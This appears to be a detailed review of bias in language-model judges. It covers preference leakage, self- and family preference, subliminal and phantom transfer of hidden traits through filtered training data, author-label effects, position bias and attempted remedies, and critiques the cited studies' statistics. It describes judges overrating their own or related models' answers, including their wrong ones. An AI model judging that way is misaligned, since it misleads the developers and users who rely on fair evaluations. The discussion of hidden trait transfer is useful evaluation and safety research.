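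The comparison also doesn't show how much the ranks of models unrelated to GPT-4 changed between the two leaderboards. Many of them probably did change, because the leaderboards use different questions and AlpacaEval adjusts for length. If these models typically moved three or four places, a gain of one place would not be evidence of leakage. The result is compatible with leakage on real leaderboards, but nearly all the evidence comes from the controlled experiments.

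### What the judges respond to

Recognition tests do not support the idea that a judge prefers its student's answers because it recognises them. When judges saw two answers, none could reliably pick out the one from its own student. Li and colleagues also showed each judge one answer at a time and asked whether it came from a model trained on that judge's data. GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 53.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 41.8%.

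These results don't rule out that a judge gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, since it could do so without being able to identify where the text came from. The judges had no reason to know that the students existed, let alone how they wrote. The small BERT classifier identified the source 82.4% of the time, but unlike the judges, it had trained on 80% of the students' answers, labelled by source, before the researchers tested it on the rest. Its success shows that each student's answers have recognisable features, but not that those features changed any verdicts.

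To test that, the researchers had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite each answer to remove its distinctive style, format or wording while keeping its meaning. Style includes tone and sentence rhythm, and wording means the choice of words and the order of phrases. The judges then compared the rewritten answers. The table gives the resulting scores in per cent, with Gemini 2.0 as the Gemini judge.

| Answers | GPT and Gemini | GPT and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
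|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| Style removed | 9.0 | 3.3 | 14.6 |
| Format removed | 9.8 | 1.9 | 14.5 |
| Wording removed | 11.2 | 2.4 | 18.2 |

This is the best evidence about the mechanism because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the score fell. Removing style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair by almost half. For Llama and Gemini, neither style nor format accounted for more than about a quarter of the score. The score for GPT and Llama was already low and hardly changed.

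The rewrites can't show how much each feature contributes. For GPT and Gemini, the three reductions are 8.5, 7.7 and 6.3 points, which add up to 22.5, more than the original score. The rewrites must therefore have removed some of the same things. A model asked to change an answer's style will probably also change some of its words and punctuation.

Two of Li and colleagues' more specific conclusions are harder to accept. They describe the effect of wording as minor, but removing it cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair by more than a third. They also suggest that GPT judges respond more to style and Llama judges more to format. But each score combines two judges, so we can't tell from it which judge responded to what, and in the Llama and Gemini pair, the scores after removing style and after removing format differed by only 0.1 points.

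The experiment also needs a control in which Qwen rewrites the answers without removing any particular feature. Any rewriting makes the two sets of answers more alike, because the same model has written both. It may also introduce mistakes or reduce real differences in quality. The control would let a developer separate the effect of removing GPT-4o's style from the effect of having Qwen rewrite the answers.

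About half of the GPT and Gemini score remained after the most effective rewrite. The researchers didn't report a version with style, format and wording all removed, so some of the remainder may come from features that a single rewrite left in place. Some may come from a model's habits in choosing content, such as which points it covers, how many examples it gives or how often it adds a warning, because a rewrite that preserves the meaning will keep these. The rest may arise because the two judges give higher scores to different qualities in an answer, which wouldn't be favouritism.

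### Whether subliminal learning could explain the rest

A student might also pick up something from its data generator that no reader can see in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported an effect of this kind, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A prompt instructs a teacher model to love owls, and the teacher then continues short lists of numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and train a student on the rest. The student often becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although it never saw the prompt and the replies never mention owls.

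If a judge's preferences reached its students in this way, developers couldn't find them by inspecting the training data or remove them by filtering out the judge's phrases or formatting.

Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning required teacher and student to share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the theory in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Under certain conditions, if two models begin with the same parameters, training one on the other's outputs moves it towards the other, whatever the outputs are about. This doesn't apply to models that began with different parameters. The main leakage experiment trained Mistral and Qwen students on data from GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, so no student shared a base model with its teacher. Subliminal learning, as Cloud and colleagues described it, therefore can't explain those results.

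Later studies disagree about how strict the requirement is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), which used ordinary text instead of numbers, a Qwen model with extra training in counting letters answered everyday instructions. A student built on the same original model learned from those answers and became 16.8 points better at counting letters. A student built on Nemotron, a different model, gained almost nothing, with an accuracy of 9.5% compared with 9.3% for a control student.

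Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models. They trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, then counted the students that were more likely to name the animal than every control student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those that passed. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14% passed, more than chance would produce, with a median gain of 2.5 points. A shared base model therefore isn't strictly necessary, but the effect was much weaker without one. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the Pythia students' general language ability.

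The effect also depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Feng and colleagues dispute that the effect is an artifact, because they got strong transfer when training all the parameters on 500,000 examples. With 25,800 examples, though, a student trained that way named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA add-on. Both students shared the teacher's base model.

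Preference leakage is much more robust than subliminal learning. It appeared in all 13 students of different sizes, none of which shared a base model with GPT-4o or Gemini. It also has a simpler explanation, since the students could copy their data generators' habits directly from the training answers, and removing some of those habits lowered the scores. Subliminal learning probably explains little of the leakage in the main experiment, but it can't be ruled out completely because it transfers weakly between different models.

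A related effect, called phantom transfer, passes more readily between model families. A teacher model with a preference answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove any answer that seems to reveal the preference, but students from other families can still acquire it. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up studies attribute this to faint traces of meaning in the text, which people and model judges can often identify. Chat answers from GPT-4o or Gemini could contain similar traces of those models' values, beyond the style and format that the rewriting experiment removed. Such traces might explain some of the leakage that remained, but that leakage would still depend on something in the text.

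A shared base model could have mattered only in the inheritance tests, where one Mistral student wrote the training data for another. Ordinary copying could also explain those results. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a Qwen student on the same Mistral-written answers and checking whether the score drops.

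## Telling favouritism from better answers

In preference leakage, self-preference and family preference, a judge gives certain answers more credit than they deserve. To measure any of them, researchers need an independent estimate of how good the answers are.

Suppose a judge compares its own answers to 100 questions with another model's and prefers its own 70 times. It may have written the better answer in all 70 cases, or in only 50 and favoured its own style in the other 20. Or it may often have been unable to tell which answer was better and chosen on some other basis, such as length, that happened to suit its own answers. Only favouring its own style is favouritism, and we can't identify it from the count alone.

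### An early finding about recognition

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested judges on summaries of news articles. They found that the better a judge was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe this relationship as linear in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* The finding suggested that judges favour their own work because they can tell it is theirs.

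The correlation has other possible explanations. A more capable model may be better at recognising its own writing and may also write better summaries, in which case it should prefer them more often. News summaries have no answer key to check their quality against. A judge can also overrate a familiar kind of text without recognising its source. In the leakage experiments by Li and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash couldn't reliably pick out its student's answers but still overrated them.

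### Questions with an answer key

Chen, Wei and colleagues used tasks where a program can check the answer: maths problems from MATH500, multiple-choice factual questions from MMLU, and programming tasks from MBPP+. Eleven judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, with each pair of answers presented in both orders.

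The informative questions are those where exactly one of the two answers is right. Here is an invented result for one judge and one rival on 500 problems, of which 180 meet that condition:

| | Problems | Judge prefers its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge's answer is right | 140 | 133 |
| Only the rival's answer is right | 40 | 30 |

The judge prefers its own answer in 163 cases and is right to do so in 133 of them. The researchers call this share, 82%, the legitimate self-preference ratio. When the judge's own answer is the wrong one, it still prefers that answer in 30 of 40 cases. This share, 75%, is the harmful self-preference propensity. Both can be high at once because a good model is seldom the one that got the question wrong.

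The study found this pattern in its strongest judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. On maths, 97% of its preferences for its own answers were legitimate, but when only the rival's answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. On MMLU, it did so 73% of the time. Models that solved more of the problems were also better at judging them, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across tasks.

The 86% figure doesn't show that authorship made any difference. In the bookshop problem, the correct total is $280. A model that adds the subtotals wrongly and answers $295 may well make the same mistake when it judges, and it would then prefer $295 to $280 whoever had written it. An answer key shows that the verdict is wrong, but not whether the judge would have made the same mistake about another model's answer.

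### Gold labels where there is no key

Chat answers and translations have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use other judges to estimate their quality. Their measure, the DBG score, is the difference between the possibly biased judge and a gold judge:

*DBG score* = (how often the judge prefers its own answers) − (how often the gold judge prefers them)

If GPT-4o preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 8B in 90% of cases, and the gold judge preferred GPT-4o's answers in 85%, the DBG score would be only 5 points, even though the 90% figure alone might look like a strong bias.

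The gold judge was a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reused these labels in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* and found kappas of 0.60 to 0.68 between pairs of the three models. They call the three neutral because none is related to the judges under test or to the rival models. Preference leakage makes that standard too low. Gemini 1.5 Flash overrated models trained on its outputs, so a gold judge should also be unrelated to the models that wrote the candidates' training data. If the gold judge favours the same style as the judge under test, both figures rise together and the DBG score stays near zero.

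Human ratings avoid this problem. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses third-party ratings, which can come from humans, to measure quality and statistically adjusts for it when comparing the scores a judge gives itself and others. Awuni and colleagues report that family bias remained after that adjustment. Roytburg and colleagues object that the method doesn't separate a judge's deserved preference for itself from an undeserved one.

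Neither kind of gold label rules out the third explanation, that the judge can't tell which answer is better. Suppose the gold judge prefers a weak model's answers in 30% of cases, and the weak model guesses when it acts as judge. It chooses its own answers half the time, so its DBG score is 20 points even though it doesn't favour either model's answers. A strong model whose answers the gold judge prefers in 70% of cases would score −20 if it also guessed.

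### Someone else's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues deal with this by keeping the judge and the question the same and changing who wrote the worse answer. They call the method the evaluator quality baseline. It works like this:

1. Find questions where the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model, according to an answer key or a gold label.
2. Show the judge both answers in both orders, and record the average probability it gives to a vote for its own.
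3. Replace the judge's answer with a substitute, written by a third model, that is also worse than the reference.
4. Record the probability of a vote for the substitute and subtract it from the first figure.

The result is the judge's extra support for a bad answer when that answer is its own:

*surplus* = average of [*P*(vote for own answer) − *P*(vote for substitute)]

In the bookshop problem, the reference might be $280, the judge's own answer $295 and the substitute $285. If the judge gives its own answer a 40% chance of beating the reference and the substitute a 38% chance, the surplus is 2 points, so the judge shows little favouritism towards its own answer even though it is bad at the problem.

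The researchers reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. The table gives some of their results as percentages, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

| Judge and task | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for substitute | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | 37.6 | 32.7 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | 42.7 | 41.3 | 1.4 |
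| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

On AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B seem to favour their own answers about equally until the baseline is applied, which shows Gemma's preference to be more than four times as large as Qwen's. A developer who ranked judges by the scores without the baseline would misjudge which ones are most biased.

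Roytburg and colleagues conclude that a judge's uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. Their abstract is worded as if the 89.6% were the part that stayed significant, but the introduction and conclusion both support the first reading. The published results do too, since the figure matches the plain average of the relative drops in 50 of their 54 comparisons, leaving out the four on news summaries. Some of these drops exceed 100% because the judge supported the substitute more than its own answer. Capping each drop at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

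The first column of the table counts every vote for the judge's own worse answer as self-preference, so even a judge choosing at random would score 50%. Most of what the baseline removes is therefore ordinary error. The remaining surplus averages about 5 points over the same 50 comparisons, which is enough to reorder closely matched candidates. About half of all the comparisons still showed a statistically significant preference. The larger Qwen judges had a clear surplus even on some tasks with an answer key.

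"Uncertainty" is also too narrow a term for the evidence. The judge may be unsure, or it may be confidently wrong in the same way as both models whose answers it is comparing. The researchers found that the spread of a judge's vote probabilities was similar whether the worse answer was its own or a substitute, which is consistent with either explanation.

### How good the substitutes are

The subtraction is fair only if the substitute answer differs from the judge's own in little besides authorship. It can understate favouritism if the substitute comes from another model in the judge's family. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 12 undeserved points and gives 10 to answers from the rest of its family. The measured surplus is 12 points with an unrelated substitute but only 2 with a related one, because the subtraction also removes the family preference.

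The substitutes included models from the judges' own families. When the researchers left these out, the results changed only marginally, so family preference probably doesn't explain the large drops. Studies that measure family preference or leakage should still exclude models from the judge's family and models trained on its outputs from the start.

The other danger is that two answers can both be worse than the reference but differ in quality, as when one has a small slip and the other is nonsense. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues tried two stricter rules on the tasks with answer keys. One allowed only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the other allowed only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. They describe the results as consistent. This holds for Qwen 2.5 72B, whose average surplus was 13 points with all substitutes and 8 under each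 stricter rule. For Llama 3.3 70B, however, the surplus was 4 points with all substitutes, 13 with the same wrong answer and 2 with the closest models. A single judge's surplus is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which matching rule was used.

The negative results on news summaries, which revisit the task from the 2024 study, need careful interpretation. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from models including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both released well after GPT-4. The gold labels came from GPT-5, a relative of GPT-4. If GPT-5 favours GPT-4's style, it will mark only GPT-4's poorest summaries as worse than the reference, and those will compare badly with the substitutes. The results cast doubt on the claim that GPT-4 favours its own summaries, but they aren't good evidence that it undervalues them.

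The same method could test for preference leakage. The developer would use a worse answer from the judge's student instead of one from the judge itself. The substitute would come from a student with the same base model but trained on data from a different generator. If the judge votes equally often for both answers, the student's score isn't inflated on those questions.

### One candidate, several judges

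The evaluator quality baseline keeps the judge fixed and changes the author. To measure family preference, Awuni and colleagues instead keep the candidate fixed and change the judge.

The four judge families each compared all six pairs of candidate families in both orders for each of 194 prompts, making 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgements. No judge evaluated its own answers, so the results concern only family preference.

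A candidate gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over both presentation orders. A judge's support for a family is the mean of these results, and 0.5 is even support. One way to look for favouritism is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620. The two candidates in each comparison share one point, so a judge's support for the four families adds up to 2, and the other three averaged (2 − 0.620) / 3 = 0.460. The difference of 0.160 looks like a strong bias. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004, so it appears unbiased by this measure.

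The three other judges gave Qwen an average of 0.544, and the Qwen judge gave it 0.076 more. Yi averaged 0.421 from the three judges other than its own, and the Yi judge also gave it 0.076 more.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average from other judges | Difference within its own judge | Difference across judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
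| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

A little algebra shows why the two differences disagree. Write the support that judge *j* gives candidate *c* as

*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*)

where *b* is the candidate's general strength and *g* is the extra support from this particular judge. For a family *f*, the difference within its own judge is 4/3 × [*b*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*)], while the difference across judges is 4/3 × *g*(*f*, *f*). The strength term cancels in the second because all four judges are assessing the same candidate. The factor of 4/3 appears because anything above the average in one cell has to come out of the other three.

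Awuni and colleagues call the difference across judges the family preference score. It averages 0.067 over the four families (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084). That is 6.7 win-rate points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of an AlpacaEval leaderboard from May 2026. The comparison is rough because the two scales differ. A repeat with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave an average of 0.066.

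### The same comparison in the leakage score

The preference leakage score also compares different judges on the same candidate. In the worked example on AlpacaEval, each judge put its own student ahead, GPT-4o by 10.2 points and Gemini by 26.4. Comparing the students under one judge at a time therefore makes Gemini look far more biased than GPT-4o.

Comparing the two judges on the same student gives a difference of 18.3 points for either student. The two differences must be equal because, with two judges and no ties, whatever one student gains from a change of judge, the other loses. With a panel of four judges, each family can have its own score, but each judge's score still depends on the other three. If those three undervalue Yi, the Yi judge will appear to favour it.

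### Whether people's ratings explain the lift

To see whether the extra support reflected quality, Awuni and colleagues had three researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Following rules set in advance, they excluded one rater who showed little agreement with the others. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48.

The researchers then used the pairs they could match to human labels to estimate how much more likely a judge is to support a candidate from its own family. A shared family raised the odds of support by about 45% before adjusting for the human verdict and 47% after. If the judges favoured those answers only because they were better in ways people could also see, the adjustment should have lowered the figure.

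This is good evidence against the explanation that the favoured answers were simply better. But the two raters disagreed on a third of the pairs, so their labels are a noisy measure of quality and remove only part of any real difference between answers. The panel matched the raters' shared verdict only 57% of the time, compared with 42% for always giving the most common label, so many of these pairs must have been hard for everyone to judge.

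### Text the judge finds predictable

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and it assigns higher probabilities to text that resembles its own writing. Several researchers have suggested that judges prefer such text because it is familiar. Stureborg and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges tend to give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text whose tokens a model assigns high probabilities.

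Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer in their panel was to the judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 when judge and candidate shared a family and −1.38 when they didn't. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%, so text from the judge's own family was roughly twice as predictable. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the effect of a shared family fell from a 35% increase in the odds of support to a 12% increase, a drop of 61% on the log-odds scale.

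That percentage isn't the share of family preference that predictability causes. Clear, well-organised text may be both easier to predict and better, and coefficients in this kind of model can change when researchers add a variable, even if that variable explains nothing. The measurement also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. A proper test would vary the predictability of answers without changing their quality.

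By contrast, an overall measure of stylistic and semantic similarity between judge and candidate did not predict support. The measure compares whole answers, so it would probably miss habits such as bulleted lists or hedging. The result therefore doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' finding that removing style or format lowered the leakage score. Predictability might also account for leakage, since a student's text should be easy for its data generator to predict. A developer can check this with any judge whose token probabilities are available.

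### Reversed verdicts

The panel's biggest fault was its sensitivity to answer order, which had nothing to do with model family. In 55.4% of pairs, the judge chose a different winner when the two answers swapped places. The rate was 42.1% for the Qwen judge, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma. Overall, the judges chose the first answer 78% of the time.

Random uncertainty about the answers can't produce a rate above 50%. Suppose a judge has a preferred answer and picks it with probability *p* each time, whatever the order. It reverses when it picks that answer once and the other answer once, which happens with probability

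2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is largest when *p* is 0.5, and it then equals 0.5. A judge that ignores the answers and picks the first position with probability *q* reverses when it picks the same position both times, with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

For Gemma's 78.8%, *q* is about 0.88, so on this account Gemma's judge chose the first answer in nearly nine cases out of ten. The Llama and Qwen rates are below 50% and could come from uncertainty, position bias or both.

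The panel study counts a pair as a tie if swapping the order of the answers reverses the verdict. This cancels the position bias but also hides any family preference in that pair. The average family preference score was 0.211 among the pairs where the verdict stayed the same, compared with 0.067 overall. These stable pairs are a selected group in which some judges appear far more often than others, so the higher figure isn't a corrected estimate. Still, it suggests that a judge with a severe position bias can seem fairer to other families than it is.

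Unequal reversal rates can also create a lift where there is no favouritism. The Qwen judge kept its verdict in 57.9% of pairs, while the other three judges did so in 40% on average. Reversals count as ties, so the other judges' support for every candidate moves closer to 0.5. Even if they had found the same advantage in Qwen's answers as the Qwen judge did, their support for Qwen would have been about 0.58 instead of 0.62. About half of Qwen's lift of 0.076 could therefore come from steadier verdicts, though this rough estimate assumes that each judge reverses equally often for every pair of candidates. The same explanation doesn't work for Yi, whose judge was about as steady as the rest.

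Removing the Qwen judge from the panel cut the average score from 0.067 to 0.037, more than removing any other judge. So the evidence that these judges favour their own model families is solid, but the size of the effect for any one family is less certain than the confidence intervals imply. Developers who use this score should report each judge's reversal rate beside it.

### Similar models from different families

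A model's family is only a rough guide to whether a judge will favour it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) instead examines functional similarity, or how alike two models' answers are, whoever made the models. The study compared judges and candidates on thousands of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. According to Awuni and colleagues' summary, judges favoured candidates whose answers were similar to their own.

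If two models tend to make the same mistakes, one is a poor judge of the other, because it will accept errors that it would have made itself. The same thing happens in the bookshop case, where the judge's own sum comes out at $295, except that here another model benefits. Shared mistakes inflate the score even without a preference for a certain style. A student may pick up its data generator's mistakes as well as its phrasing, so a leakage score could reflect both shared errors and stylistic favouritism. Answer keys help to separate the two, since a developer can check whether the judge overrates the student's correct answers or only its errors.

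### Rubrics and families

Some judges favour their own model family even when they grade with a rubric, which ought to leave less room for favouritism than one overall verdict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with a list of criteria for each. Judges from the Gemma family tended to overestimate Gemma models, and Gemma 4B overestimated itself by nearly 11 points. The Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family.

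The researchers also modelled the chance that a judge would wrongly credit an answer on a given criterion. They tested whether features of the criterion, such as its length, its subject and whether it described a merit or a fault, made this more likely when the answer was the judge's own. Criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, produced comparatively little bias. This fits the pattern in preference leakage, where maths questions had the lowest score. A judge has much less to interpret in a criterion such as "gives the dose in milligrams" than in "communicates with empathy".

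### Telling the judge who wrote it

In all these tests, the judge had to work from the answers alone. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt names an answer's author. Their ten judges included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with reasoning effort set to high where the model allowed it.

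To keep writing style out of the experiment, the researchers had each model choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, such as descriptions of a character or setting, so the judges saw no model-written text. Each model did this 30 times. The judges then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the models' choices were still recognisably different.

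Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues fitted a model that accounts for each judge's strictness and for how well each author's selections score in general. After this adjustment, judges favoured their own selections by an average of 0.18 points. The gap fell to almost zero when Chae and colleagues left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything the same few scores.

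The researchers say that self-preference disappeared. It did on average, but the results varied considerably between judges. Some judges may have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down. An average near zero would hide both, so someone choosing a single judge needs the figure for that judge.

In the second experiment, the researchers paired one of a judge's own selections with one from another model that the judge had scored almost equally when neither was labelled. They then showed the judge each selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The judge scored selections 0.43 points higher on average when they were labelled as its own. The true source of a selection had no detectable effect on its score.

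All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised scores for the first group and lowered them for the second. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised scores for the first group without reliably lowering them for the second, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the second. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores for both groups, but more for the second.

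The design used by Chae and colleagues can't really test whether familiar text is an important cause of self-preference, although they take their results as evidence that it isn't. Every selection consisted of sentences from the same list, so no judge was reading prose in its own style, and the predictability that Awuni and colleagues measured was largely absent. The two studies are compatible if judges respond both to text that resembles their own and to labels that identify text as their own.

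The label effect also appeared in full-length research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, labelling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. An author label can therefore change which weaknesses a judge identifies as well as how high it scores the work. Prompts that ask a model to review and improve "your previous answer" supply this label, and a developer can measure its effect by giving the judge the same answer again, labelled as another model's work.

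## Reducing favour for related models

Hiding who wrote each answer may not stop a judge from favouring text that resembles its own. Many judges already reason before giving a verdict, and the evidence on whether this makes them fairer is mixed. Reasoning often makes a judge less likely to defend its own wrong answers, but it made little difference in the one comparison of remedies that involved a judge's students.

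### Error Bias

Li and colleagues compared five remedies on pairs of answers that people had already judged. They measured the results with Error Bias, which checks whether a judge's mistakes lean towards one model, called the target:

*Error Bias* = (judge picks target, people picked other) / (people picked other) − (judge picks other, people picked target) / (people picked target)

Here is an invented example with 200 pairs:

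| People preferred | Pairs | Judge disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The other model's answer | 120 | 36 |
| The target's answer | 80 | 8 |

The judge wrongly picks the target in 36 of 120 pairs (30%) and wrongly rejects it in 8 of 80 (10%). The Error Bias is the difference, 20 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. A judge that is wrong 40% of the time in both directions would have an Error Bias of zero, so a developer should also report accuracy.

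A fair judge can also get a high Error Bias score if one model is much better than the other. Suppose the target wrote the better answer in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and that people and the judge each get 10% of pairs wrong, independently. People will prefer the other model in 260 pairs, and in 80 of those the target was really better. The judge disagrees with people in 90 of the 260 pairs, or 35%. It also disagrees in 90 of the 740 pairs where people preferred the target, or 12%. The Error Bias is 22 points, although the judge favours neither model. Comparing two judges' scores on the same pairs is therefore safer than drawing conclusions from one score.

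### Five remedies compared

The test pairs came from three collections of human preferences, including MT-Bench. GPT-4 was the target model and apparently also the judge.

| Set-up | Error Bias |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 17.8 |
| Warning against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Li and colleagues call these results preliminary and give neither the number of pairs nor error margins. Reasoning lowered the score by 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Only contextual calibration, which adjusts the judge's scores afterwards, made a large difference.

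The test may not have measured preference leakage. The main text describes pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, but the appendix describes pairs in which GPT-4 wrote one answer and its student wrote the other. If the appendix is right, a positive score means that GPT-4 favoured its own answers over its student's, which is self-preference, and any leakage would lower the score. GPT-4 was also much stronger than Vicuna or Alpaca, so some of the 17.8 points could come from mistakes in the human labels, as in the example above.

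The warning's failure is unsurprising, since a judge can't easily follow an instruction not to favour a related model when it can't tell which answer that model wrote.

The paraphrasing result is harder to reconcile with the rewriting experiment, where removing style cut one leakage score by almost half. The two tests used different pairs and different measures, and it's unclear whether the paraphrasing here applied to the prompt or the answers. If much of the Error Bias came from noisy labels, paraphrasing couldn't have removed that part.

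### Reasoning about one's own mistakes

Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested whether reasoning changes how often judges prefer their own wrong answers to a rival's right ones. They ran five Llama and Qwen judges, first without written reasoning and then with step-by-step reasoning. They also tested five models of matching sizes that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average percentage for each set of five judges, calculated from their results.

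| Task | No reasoning | Step by step | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50 | 29 | 22 |
| MMLU | 66 | 54 | 49 |
| MBPP+ | 52 | 32 | 11 |

Reasoning reduced every judge's favour for related models on every task. It helped least on the factual questions in MMLU, probably because longer reasoning can't supply a fact the judge lacks. It helped most on programming, where the long-reasoning judges used about 1,300 tokens per verdict, enough to trace what a function does.

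The last column doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because those judges are different models. They also wrote their own answers, so "its own wrong answer" refers to a different set of answers. The first two columns make a fairer comparison, because the same model wrote the answers and judged them both times.

Even there, a lower figure doesn't always mean a better verdict, because the measure counts only the cases where the judge prefers its own answer. A judge that used to choose its own wrong answer and now declares a tie has improved by this measure, but it still hasn't recognised the right answer.

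Reasoning also gives the judge a second attempt at the question. If it now finds the right answer, it would reject a wrong one regardless of who wrote it. This makes its verdicts more accurate, but is little evidence of whether it favours related models less.

Roytburg and colleagues tried to separate the two with their evaluator quality baseline, which subtracts the judge's support for another model's bad answer from its support for its own. They reran the step-by-step test with the same five judges. The table gives this difference in support, in percentage points, without and then with reasoning.

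| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning reduces self-preference inconsistently, and they report a rise on MMLU and among the Qwen judges. However, their own figures show that the surplus on MMLU fell for all five judges. The judges' total support for their own wrong answers did rise, from an average of 56% to 60%, but their support for other models' wrong answers rose by more. Reasoning therefore seems to have made these judges worse at MMLU but less biased towards their own answers. On maths, the surplus rose sharply for two of the Qwen judges.

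These before-and-after figures need caution because the two sets of results cover different numbers of cases. For Qwen 2.5 7B on maths, for example, Roytburg and colleagues list 29 cases without reasoning and 148 with it. They also didn't reproduce the large drop on maths that Chen and colleagues found. Average support for the judge's own wrong answer was 38% without reasoning and 37% with it. The results may differ because Roytburg and colleagues average the probability of a vote, while Chen and colleagues count final verdicts after combining both answer orders.

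Reasoning probably helps a judge catch more errors in work that it can check, including its own answers. But nobody has shown that reasoning removes a preference for a familiar style. A judge with that preference could even adjust its criteria to fit a familiar answer, as the reasoning judges adjusted theirs in the false-majority test by Wang, Lou and colleagues.

### What a rationale could reveal

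A judge's rationale may mention a feature that its student inherited, even if the judge can't recognise the student's answers and so won't give their relationship as a reason for its preference. For example, if the student has learned to end every answer with a tip, the judge might repeatedly praise "practical closing advice" without noting that it has the same habit.

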